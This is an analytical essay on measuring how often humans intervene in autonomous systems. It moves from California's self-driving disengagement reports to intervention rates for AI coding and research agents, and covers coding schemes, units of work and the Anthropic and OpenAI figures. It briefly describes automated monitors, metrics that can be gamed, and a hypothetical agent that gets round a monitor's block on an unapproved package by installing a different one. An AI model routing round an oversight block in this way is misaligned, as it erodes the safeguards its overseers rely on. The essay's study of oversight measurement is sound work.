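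Either company could also have published more informative figures, such as its miles by city and vehicle, or its takeovers sorted by what would have happened without them. Waymo did something like this for Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles in the area of its driverless service and lists every actual contact with another road user or object, along with the takeovers that would have ended in contact according to simulations. This is far more useful than a takeover rate alone, although readers have to trust the company's simulator.

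### What California requires now

California has abolished the annual disengagement report. The reports that the California DMV (2026) released in February, covering the year to November 2025, were the last before the change. The department announced the new rules on April 28 in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now file several monthly reports on their testing:

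| Report | What the company must record |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless test car gets stuck, with how long it was stuck and what people did to move it |
| Hard braking | Each time the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |
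| Mileage | Autonomous miles for each car, divided between testing with and without a driver |

Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports, in line with a federal order. The requirement to file the four monthly reports began 120 days after the regulations took effect. If the regulations took effect on the day they were announced, the requirement began in late August 2026, and the public may never see comparable figures for the nine months after November 2025.

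The DMV's first proposal, in April 2025, would have kept disengagements and widened the definition to include any takeover that a test driver thought appropriate. Companies would have had to choose a cause from a fixed list and give the software version. They could have left out planned tests, which would have settled one of the old definition's hard cases. For driverless cars, a disengagement would have included a remote worker driving the car or bringing it to a safe stop, but not routine advice of the kind Cruise's staff gave.

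Companies collectively opposed this requirement, arguing that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the available measures because drivers often take over for routine reasons or out of caution. The California DMV accepted the argument and removed the requirement, writing that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance.

The new rules fix some of the old problems. The threshold for hard braking is physical, so a computer can apply it and two companies should get the same answer from the same data. Companies must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. A driver who takes over early at a construction site no longer worsens the company's figures, which reduces the pressure not to intervene.

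A company employee still has to decide whether a driver took over "in response to" a failure or merely out of caution. If a car plans a bad turn while every sensor and program is working normally, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, although the definition does cover degraded performance. Companies must give the coordinates of each failure to four decimal places, or about 11 metres, but they report mileage only by car and type of permit, so readers still cannot calculate a failure rate for each type of road. The new reports may be better evidence about safety, but they contain less information about how often people chose to step in.

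### Crash rates and what they miss

As its fleet grew, Waymo moved to comparing its crashes with a human benchmark, calculated by multiplying the rate at which people crash in the same cities by the miles its driverless cars have covered. In 2024, Waymo estimated that typical drivers would have had 63 injury crashes over 21.2 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*. Its own cars had fewer than a third as many.

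This comparison avoids several of the earlier distortions. Crashes are harder than takeovers to exclude by changing the definition, and a company cannot improve its crash rate by telling drivers to wait. Remote help does not distort the result either, because the comparison measures the safety of the whole service, including the people who support it. For the same reason, a crash rate is a poor measure of how autonomous the cars are. If Waymo doubled its remote staff and crashes fell, the benchmark would improve even though the cars had become more dependent on people.

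Crash rates also take far more driving to measure. Templeton estimates that people have a crash serious enough for a police report about once every 500,000 miles. A car as safe as a person would average only 0.2 such crashes over the distance Baidu drove in 2019. Disengagements were an attractive measure because even a small test programme had plenty of them. By 2024 Waymo had driven enough miles to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but experts who had worked on benchmarks for such comparisons told NBC Bay Area that it might be too early for firm conclusions.

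In 2026, Waymo claimed that over 170 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, though some safety advocates consider the data incomplete (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt. If so, the incidents added miles but no crashes to its record, which would have lowered its crash rate very slightly.

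An average over 170 million miles can be accurate and still hide a failure like this, because most of those miles had no construction closures. Even a car that handled closures badly would look safe overall. Unlike human drivers, the cars also share their software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the others will make the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. The DMV acted on what the cars had done in particular places, without waiting for the average to change.

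### The same distortions in AI research

AI companies that publish intervention rates have similar incentives and more freedom, since no regulator defines what counts as an intervention or the unit of work. The table shows how each distortion would probably appear with research agents.

| Distortion | Driving case | Deliberate or honest? | Likely form in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work gets harder or easier | Waymo's rate worsened with a new vehicle and a new city | Honest selection | Researchers give a better agent harder projects, so it needs as much help as before; or they delegate only routine jobs, and the rate falls |
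| Successful work leaves the record | Waymo's commercial rides were not in the test data | Honest; a limit of the rule | Reliable tasks move into automatic pipelines that nobody logs as sessions, leaving the difficult ones |
| Ranking on little work | Baidu came first with six disengagements | No evidence of gaming; readers over-interpreted the table | A laboratory leads a comparison on the strength of a few dozen long tasks |
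| Help through an uncounted channel | Cruise's remote assistants | Allowed by the rule; no evidence that Cruise did it to lower the rate | A researcher repairs the code in her own editor, or a second AI system corrects the agent |
| Escape by classification | Tesla called its system driver assistance | Deliberate classification; motive unproven | A company labels difficult sessions "interactive" and reports only the "autonomous" ones |
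| Pressure not to intervene | Uber had a target for miles per intervention | Target documented; no known order to hold back | Managers praise teams with low rates, so researchers check less and let doubtful experiments finish |
| An average hides a shared failure | Waymo's cars drove through freeway construction zones | Honest; a limit of averages | Many copies of one agent make the same mistake, such as training on test data, across hundreds of experiments |

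## Deciding what counts as an intervention in research work

A laboratory's choice of which human actions to count as interventions can change the total several-fold. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents raised 125 problems that they could not resolve. Another agent, the "User Delegator", resolved 96 of them on the user's behalf, and the other 29 reached a person. The researchers reported 29 interventions, or about five per program. Counting every request for help would have given about 21 per program. They also left out four quick recoveries, such as restarting an agent that had hung, although three of the 29 interventions they counted were also restarts.

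### Eight classes of event

A coding scheme sorts logged events into classes, and each class needs a test that two people would apply in the same way. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how software engineering students oversee AI, recorded four things about each intervention: what triggered it, the student's reason, the action taken and the means. Recording these separately helps because people take the same action for different reasons. A researcher might stop an agent because it has made a mistake or because she has changed her mind, and only the first case is evidence about the agent.

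The scheme below sorts events mainly by their reason. Some events would pass several tests, so raters should start at the top and stop at the first test an event passes.

| Class | Test | Does it show a limit of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Block by an automated monitor | Software, with no person involved, stopped or refused an action | Possibly, but no human intervened, so it needs a separate count |
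| Repair after delivery | The agent had reported the task finished, and someone then fixed the work or sent it back because of a fault | Yes |
| Takeover | A person did part of the assigned work herself | Yes, unless she preferred or had planned to do that part |
| Routine approval | The agent asked permission for an action, and a person allowed it unchanged | No; it reflects the permission settings |
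| Change of goal | The work met the instructions so far, but the person now wants something else | No |
| Correction of an error | The work was wrong, stuck or more than the person asked for, judged by what the agent knew or could have looked up | Yes |
| Missing access or information | The agent needed a password, file or fact that it had no way to get | No; it reflects how people set up the task |
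| Answer to the agent's question | The agent asked for a choice or a clarification, and a person gave one | Only if a competent colleague would not have needed to ask |

The hardest distinction to draw is between an error and missing information. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), which trains a system to step in when a coding agent goes wrong, offers a usable test. It labels an action "redirect" if concrete evidence shows that the action may prevent the agent from completing the task and guidance would let the agent recover. It uses "hard-pause" if progress depends on information, authorisation or preferences that the agent does not have. Everything else is labelled "allow", including cases where the agent is already fixing its own mistake. But the test covers only whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to complete the task. An experiment with the wrong batch size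 can finish and still produce a worthless result, so research needs a stricter standard, such as whether the result would be valid.

Sometimes a person intervenes to state a preference they had not mentioned, which is neither an agent error nor a change of goal. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often named no brand until they saw the agent heading for one they did not want. Under the scheme, this is missing information. Similarly, a research team might have a preferred baseline that it has never written down. Telling the agent about it would supply missing information, but the same message would be a correction if the team had already written the preference down where the agent could find it.

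Participants in that study also took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly when a mistake would have been hard to undo or the agent had failed at the task before. Test drivers do the same when they take the wheel ahead of a construction zone. Unlike a car company, a laboratory can often save a copy of the project at the moment of the takeover and let the agent continue from there to see whether it would have failed.

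The number of approvals is weak evidence about an agent because its developer largely decides how many are required. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can change how much autonomy an agent has without changing its capabilities. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator to observer. A laboratory that moved its staff from approving actions to observing them would log far fewer approvals with the same model.

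Automated monitors make it unclear whether "the agent" is the model alone or the model and monitor together. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects a coding agent's misbehaviour mid-task and gives it guidance, as a person otherwise might. With this system, people have fewer errors to correct even if the underlying model is no better. The model and monitor together do need less human help, but it would be misleading to credit the drop to the model. Counting automated blocks and corrections separately lets a reader see how much help the monitor gave.

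### One session under three definitions

Suppose the researcher from the first section wants to know whether her duplicate filter also helps a larger model, and she sends the agent twelve messages. A narrow definition counts corrections and takeovers before delivery. A middle definition adds answers, repairs, and providing missing access or information, so it covers all the help that kept the work from stopping or coming out wrong. A broad definition counts every human action that fits a class.

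| | What the researcher does | Class | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a test of the filter on the larger model | Opening request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Allows the agent to start a training job | Routine approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Chooses between two test sets that the agent suggests | Answer to a question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Gives it access to the unfiltered data | Missing access | 0 | 1 | 1 |
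| 5 | Allows it to delete temporary files | Routine approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Points out that it has ignored the team's written guide and used the small model's learning rate | Correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Refuses to let it overwrite the original model and tells it to save a copy | Correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Asks how long the run will take | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Decides to measure the model's programming ability too | Change of goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
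| 10 | Announces that she has fixed a data-loading bug that the agent twice failed to fix | Takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Allows it to post the results on the team's page | Routine approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | Finds the next day that an average includes a crashed run, and sends it back | Repair after delivery | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Total** | | **3** | **6** | **10** |

During the session, an automated monitor also stops the agent from installing an unapproved package, and the agent finds a different one. No person acts, so the event doesn't count toward any of the totals.

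The middle definition fits the question of autonomy best, because it measures how much help the work needed. But it includes message 4, which was hardly the agent's fault, so the laboratory should also publish the classes separately. The broad count is the easiest to change without improving the agent. If the researcher switches on automatic approval, messages 2, 5 and 11 disappear and the total falls from ten to seven. Message 7 disappears too, because the agent no longer asks before it overwrites the original model. If she notices the damage, she has to repair it later.

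A laboratory also needs a rule for messages that contain several corrections. The formula in the first section assumes one intervention per fault, which suggests counting two unrelated corrections in one message as two interventions. If the laboratory counted messages instead, researchers could lower the count by putting more corrections in each message. If the agent repeats a fault after the researcher has corrected it, each further correction should also count, because it is additional help.

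Real logs show gaps at least as large as the one in this example. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they objected after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Users objected in at least one of these ways in 50.2% of turns, eleven times the rate of interruptions alone. As with Apple's "important" disengagements, a reader who did not know that the definition had changed could mistake the difference for progress.

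### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic combined whole Claude Code sessions with 998,481 individual actions from its public API, which customers use to run their own agents. Claude classified the data through a tool designed to protect users' privacy, so Anthropic's staff could not check the labels against the underlying records, although they validated the method on internal data where they could.

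Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a 39% drop. This is the result closest to an intervention rate, but the post reporting it does not define an intervention. The post also presents the average, which appears to cover all sessions, alongside a success rate for only the hardest of four classes of task. People may therefore have been intervening less on easy work while hard work needed as much help as before.

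A later post, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, comes closer to a definition. It reports that the rate at which staff "correct, redirect, or take over mid-task" had fallen steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended tasks. That wording resembles the narrow definition. The post also puts Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded "without requiring corrections", so the two trends partly overlap, and measured success could rise if researchers corrected fewer of the agent's mistakes.

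The February study is more informative about why work stopped. Claude sorted 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The last column shows where each reason would fall in the eight-class scheme.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Answer to a question |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing information |
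| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Answer to a question |
| Agent | To request passwords or other access | 12% | Missing access |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% | Routine approval |
| Person | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Missing information or correction |
| Person | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Correction |
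| Person | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Takeover by choice |
| Person | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | Takeover by choice |
| Person | To change the requirements | 5% | Change of goal |

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, combines corrections with missing context. If most of these interruptions were corrections, the agent would be at fault in about half of all interruptions, but if most supplied missing context, the people who wrote the requests would share much of the blame. At least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows) have no clear connection to a limit of the agent. Almost a third of interruptions have no listed reason, because Anthropic published only the common ones.

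Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and regards these stops as a useful form of oversight. On complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. If a laboratory counted every human answer to an agent's question as a failure, its developers would have a reason to train agents that guess instead of asking. Ignoring these answers would make an agent that asked about everything look fully autonomous. It is more sensible to count answers separately and check a sample of the questions to see how many the agent could have settled itself.

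How often Claude asks questions is uncertain. Baumann and colleagues found that it stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, far less than Anthropic reported. Their users may have been different. They may also have undercounted, because they illustrate these stops with Claude Code's dedicated question tool. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary text.

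Anthropic also acknowledges that its data come from one company and a few months, and that Claude Code users mostly write software, which is unusually easy to test and review. For the API sample, it cannot see whether a person checks the work later, outside the records. Manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involved, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance because the agent was analysing a message that a person had written. An automated count of interventions could easily make the same mistake in research logs, which are full of text by people who are not supervising the work.

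### Why approvals and interruptions can move in opposite directions

Experienced Claude Code users use auto-approve more than new users, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A user who approves each action can object by refusing permission, but once she turns the prompts off, she can only interrupt or complain afterwards.

Suppose two people each supervise 100 turns, and each turn includes six actions that would normally need permission. The beginner answers all 600 prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of such prompts. At that rate the beginner refuses 42 actions, and she also interrupts five turns. The experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts nine turns. She interrupts 80% more often than the beginner, but her total number of interventions, counting approvals, is 98% lower (9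 against 605). Objections, meaning refusals and interruptions, fall from 47 to 9. Some of the 38 missing objections may have been needless, and others may have been responses to errors that nobody now catches. To tell which, a laboratory has to log refusals separately from approvals and count a refusal as a correction when the agent was at fault.

Anthropic also notes that Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from other users from the start.

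On the API, people were less involved in harder work. Claude detected some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A laboratory that counted approvals might conclude that its agents were most autonomous on the hardest work, where they may need the most help.

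An approval does not show that someone has checked the action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The autonomy given to agents also varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If the same is true of researchers, hiring a few trusting ones could lower a laboratory's approval count more than a better model would. The sample was not representative and the habits were self-reported, but both results support leaving routine approvals out of the main figure.

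### Earlier figures from Anthropic's staff

Before the February study, Anthropic published related figures in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest run of agent actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
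| Estimated task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The agent more than doubled its longest run of actions while people sent it a third fewer messages, and the work seems to have become harder. Together, these changes are better evidence of growing autonomy than a fall in messages alone because, if the complexity scores are right, easier work cannot explain them. But the number of messages is a crude measure of intervention, because a message could be an opening request, a correction, a new task or thanks.

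In August 2025, which both studies cover, staff averaged 4.1 human turns per transcript by one count and 5.4 interventions per session by the other. The turns presumably include the opening request, which would leave about three messages that could be interventions. Either the February study counted actions that are not messages, such as approvals, or the two studies drew on different samples. Joining the figures into one series running from 6.2 to 3.3 would therefore be a mistake, even though both come from the same company and product.

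In a survey that was also part of the 2025 study, over half of the 132 engineers and researchers said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Respondents described checking Claude's output closely where quality mattered. Most of that checking would not show up in a count of turns unless it led to a new message.

### Letting a language model classify the messages

Laboratories can't have people read millions of messages, so a language model has to sort most of them. Baumann and colleagues published enough detail for readers to judge how well this works. Two of the researchers first refined their written definitions until they agreed on how to label ten user messages. They then independently labelled 90 more as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. They chose the same label for 88.9% of these messages and agreed on whether the message was pushback for 94.4%.

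Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the choice between pushback and no pushback, *p*ₑ was about 0.5, so κ = (0.944 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.89. With all four labels, κ was 0.83. Both values are high, although raters who had not written the definitions would probably agree less.

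The models did worse. Qwen 3.5-9B, which labelled the full dataset, matched the researchers' agreed labels on 67% of 100 test messages, and on 79% when it only had to detect pushback. GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 83% but cost too much to run because it had to read the whole preceding session for each message.

Errors of this size distort trends as well as levels. Let π be the true share of messages that are interventions, *s* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *q* the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

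*m* = *s*π + *q*(1 − π)

Suppose *s* = 0.79 and *q* = 0.21, which gives 79% accuracy on both kinds of message. If the true share halves from 46% to 23%, the measured share falls only from 48% to 34%. The laboratory would report a 28% improvement when the true improvement was 50%. It can reverse the calculation with π = (*m* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*), but only if it knows *s* and *q*. A test of 100 messages is too small to measure them precisely, because it leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 79%.

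The correction also assumes that *s* and *q* stay constant. They will change if the laboratory switches to a newer classifier, or if a better agent makes subtler mistakes and so draws subtler complaints. The laboratory should have people label a fresh sample in each period, and should run any new classifier on old logs before adopting it. A company that uses its own model both to do the work and to label the interventions has an extra reason to ask outsiders to label some of the sample.

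Even a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the faults in its definitions. In the instructions Baumann and colleagues gave the model, "correction" covers messages that supply missing context, point out mistakes or change the requirements. These are three separate classes in the scheme above, and only the second clearly shows a limit of the agent. Their 46% is therefore a fair measure of how often users redirected the agent or objected to its work, but it overstates how often the agent was wrong.

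### Instructions given in advance

People can reduce the number of interventions by giving the same help earlier. The researcher in the example could have named the test set, arranged access to the data and reminded the agent about the learning rate when she made her opening request. Messages 3, 4 and 6 would then have been unnecessary. The narrow count would have fallen from three to two, the middle count from six to three and the broad count from ten to seven, yet she would have made the same decisions and done nearly the same work.

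The effect could be large. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt from a person with expert knowledge of the task led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions. Experts and novices differ in other ways, but the gap persisted when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar value. An agent can therefore look twice as autonomous because the person instructing it knows exactly what to ask for. The study also found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Decisions about what to do are the easiest to move into an opening request, where a count of interventions would miss them.

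Writing everything down in advance takes time, and people sometimes decide against it. One Anthropic employee described a "cold start problem" in which the employee knew a great deal about the team's code that Claude did not, and could either keep refining the prompt or just do the job. When people do the job themselves, there is no session and there are no interventions to count, although their choice shows a limit of the agent as clearly as a takeover would.

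A simple safeguard is to measure how much people write as well as how often they step in. Baumann and colleagues divide the total characters in a user's prompts, including the opening request, by the lines of code the user finally keeps. By that measure, people put more effort into prompting when the agent wrote over 99% of the code than when they shared the writing with it. The measure leaves out time spent planning and reading, as the researchers point out, and lines of code are a poor unit for measuring research. Even so, if a laboratory's intervention rate halved while its opening prompts doubled in length, it would have good reason to doubt that its agents had become more independent.

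Prompt length doesn't include instructions that people store elsewhere. Some coding agents can load "skills", or reusable sets of instructions, and in SWE-chat they did so in 28% of Claude Code sessions. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes turning users' past interventions into skills automatically, so that the agent stops repeating a mistake. A correction that someone writes once and the agent uses in 500 sessions takes almost no human time per session, and the laboratory benefits from the fall in interventions. That fall is a weaker sign of autonomy if researchers have to rewrite the instructions for every project. Logging the time they spend on these files, and dividing it among the sessions that use them, would distinguish the two cases.

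Counting should start as soon as the agent begins work on a request, including any planning. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. In SWE-chat, the step that ends this mode made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption, so many people evidently read the plan and stopped the agent there. A laboratory that starts counting only when the agent begins to carry out the plan will miss these corrections, and its intervention rate will fall as more of its staff use the planning mode.

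## Choosing the unit of work and calculating the rate

Once a laboratory has decided which human actions to count, it has to divide the count by an amount of work. A computer can exactly count units such as turns, tokens and hours of running time, but these mostly measure how busy an agent was. Units that come closer to measuring work depend on someone's estimate of a job's size, or on how people chose to divide the job up.

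### Nine possible units

The table lists changes that would affect the rate even if the agent needed as much help with the same work. A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its job.

| Unit | The rate falls if | The rate rises if |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | People hand over the same job in smaller pieces, or chat with the agent more | People put more of the job into each request |
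| Session | People open a new session for every small question | People keep one session open for days |
| Tool call (one use of a tool, such as opening a file) | The agent works in smaller steps, or subagents repeat each other's searches | The agent writes one script that replaces twenty calls |
| Token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) | The model reasons at greater length, or subagents write reports to each other | A new model is more concise |
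| Agent running time | The model is slower, the agent waits for long training runs, or several agents run in parallel | The model is faster |
| Human-equivalent hour | Estimates of human time drift upwards | Estimates of human time drift downwards |
| Completed task | People split projects into smaller tasks | People combine tasks, or abandon more of them after intervening |
| Accepted code change | Agents submit one change as five, or reviewers become more lenient | More of the work is analysis, which produces no code |
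| Experiment | Cheaper computing lets agents run more variants of each test | Experiments become larger and fewer |

Some of these changes are already large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If that researcher had intervened equally often in both months, the rate per token would have fallen by more than 98%. The cost of the tokens used has also risen quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI said that more activity, more expensive models, and changes in the models' behaviour or the software around them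 could all have contributed.

Counting tokens also gives little weight to work that takes few tokens, such as planning. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. The fraction would probably be small even if agents did much of the planning, because a decision to drop a line of research takes a sentence, while the code to pursue it takes thousands of tokens.

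Some turns are conversation rather than work. In one week of June 2026, only 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, according to Johnston and colleagues. A researcher who asks an agent three questions about its results adds three turns but perhaps no work. Counting experiments has a similar problem. If a team starts repeating every run with three random seeds, it triples its number of experiments, and its interventions per experiment could fall by two-thirds. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown, and the company describes such counts as easy to measure and hard to interpret.

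Running time is the most misleading unit when agents work in parallel. OpenAI's agent-workdays per human workday rose from 3.1 in August to 5.7 in October, which would have cut the intervention rate per agent-workday by 46% if people had intervened just as often each day. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A laboratory therefore has to choose whether to add up the hours of every agent and subagent or measure the elapsed time of the whole job. It also has to decide whether waiting time counts, because an agent that checks a ten-hour training run once an hour might be active for ten minutes in total.

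If a researcher corrects the lead agent and it passes the correction to five subagents, the laboratory should count one intervention, because a person acted only once. It should count corrections that the lead agent makes on its own initiative as automated.

### One log in four units

Suppose a team compares its logs for March and September. By September, the team has a faster model, gives the agent jobs twice as long, and lets the agent start subagents.

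| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 300 | 400 | +33% |
| Sessions | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Turns | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Agent running hours, all agents added together | 400 | 1,600 | +300% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 600 | 1,200 | +100% |
| **Interventions per session** | 1.50 | 2.00 | **+33%** |
| **Interventions per turn** | 0.30 | 0.50 | **+67%** |
| **Interventions per agent running hour** | 0.75 | 0.25 | **−67%** |
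| **Interventions per human-equivalent hour** | 0.50 | 0.33 | **−33%** |

The team could truthfully report that its agents need two-thirds more help or two-thirds less, depending on the unit. Using clock hours would change the rate again. If the September sessions lasted 320 hours in total, with an average of five agents running, the rate would be 1.25 interventions per clock hour, up from 0.75 in March, when one agent worked at a time.

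The one-third fall in the rate is the best summary of this log, because the team got twice as much work done with only a third more interventions. The speed of the model, the number of subagents and the length of a session do not affect the rate. But the fall depends on the team's estimate of 1,200 hours for the September jobs. If that estimate was 50% too high, the jobs amounted to 800 hours and the rate was still 0.50.

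### Estimating how long a person would have taken

METR bases its published time horizons on work that people did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) covers 170 tasks and uses skilled people's attempts to estimate how long each takes someone who knows the field but not the particular job. A laboratory can't collect such attempts for thousands of delegated tasks, so it has to estimate the times another way, usually with a language model.

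The time estimate needs to assume the same kind of person throughout. A researcher might repair her own data pipeline in an hour, while an equally skilled newcomer would need four. Using the newcomer as the standard would cut the intervention rate for that job to a quarter. The person's occupation matters too, because people also use agents for work outside their own. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, over a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. An accountant might need a week for a script that a programmer could write in an afternoon. Any of these standards could work if the laboratory states it and uses it consistently.

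Drifting estimates also distort results that a laboratory groups by task length. If a new estimator makes every task look 20% longer, tasks once estimated at three and a half hours move from the two-to-four-hour group to the four-to-eight-hour group, where they are among the easiest. The shorter group loses its hardest tasks and gains some easier ones that used to fall below two hours. Success rates would probably rise in both groups even though the agent and the tasks had not changed.

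The obvious check is to have people do a small random sample of the tasks from each period without the agent. Twenty tasks averaging six hours would take 120 hours of skilled labour, which a large laboratory could manage. This would reveal a large drift but not a small one, because people differ widely in how long they take.

A laboratory can avoid estimating the size of the work by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) assigned participants at random to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

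The pilot also measured time instead of counting actions. An intervention count gives a one-line reminder the same weight as an afternoon of debugging, so a laboratory could see fewer interventions while its researchers spent more time on each. Measuring active human time would reveal this. But that time includes the participants' thinking and their own share of the work, so it measures how much people get out of the agent more directly than how independent the agent is. One optimisation task is also a narrow sample of research. Repeating a few fixed tasks with each new model would be a useful check on an intervention rate from everyday work, but could not replace it.

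### A rate per hour and a share of tasks with none

Many published figures give the share of tasks that needed no intervention, which can change even when the number of interventions per hour does not. If an agent does ten tasks of equal length and people intervene ten times, the hourly rate is the same however the interventions are spread across the tasks. But the share of tasks that needed no intervention is 0% if people intervened once in each task and 90% if all ten interventions were in a single task.

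The share of work units that need no intervention is useful to a manager who wants to know how often she can leave an agent alone. The number of interventions per unit is better for estimating how much supervision a given amount of work will need. A laboratory should publish both, because the share could improve while the rate worsens if an agent needs help on fewer units but requires more interventions on each.

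The share also depends on how long the tasks are. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate *R*, the share of tasks of length *h* that need none is

share with none = *e*^(−*Rh*)

At 0.5 interventions per human-equivalent hour, about 22% of three-hour tasks would need no help, but only 5% of six-hour tasks would. If a team moved to longer tasks, the share needing no help would fall even though the agent needed the same amount of help per hour.

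The rate also depends on how tasks are weighted. If an agent does ninety ten-minute tasks alone and needs help with ten eight-hour tasks, it has handled 90% of the tasks unaided but only 16% of the hours. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI, so many trivial tasks would barely raise it.

Unaided success is stricter than needing no intervention, because the task must also end correctly.

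### OpenAI's September figures

In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them between January and July. An "agentic classifier", presumably a model that can use tools to investigate what happened, judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. Success rates generally rose in several groups, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

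"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI also notes that its data cover most, but not all, use of coding agents.

The intervention rate covers only successful tasks, so it is easy to misread. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, finishes 30 alone, finishes 40 with help and fails at 30. People intervened in 57% of the successes. If people instead abandon 20 of the tasks they would have helped finish, the agent still finishes 30 alone but only 20 with help, and the rate falls to 40%. The agent would appear to need less help, even though it had not improved and the laboratory had finished less work. Dividing unaided successes by all 100 tasks avoids this problem, because the result is 30% in both cases.

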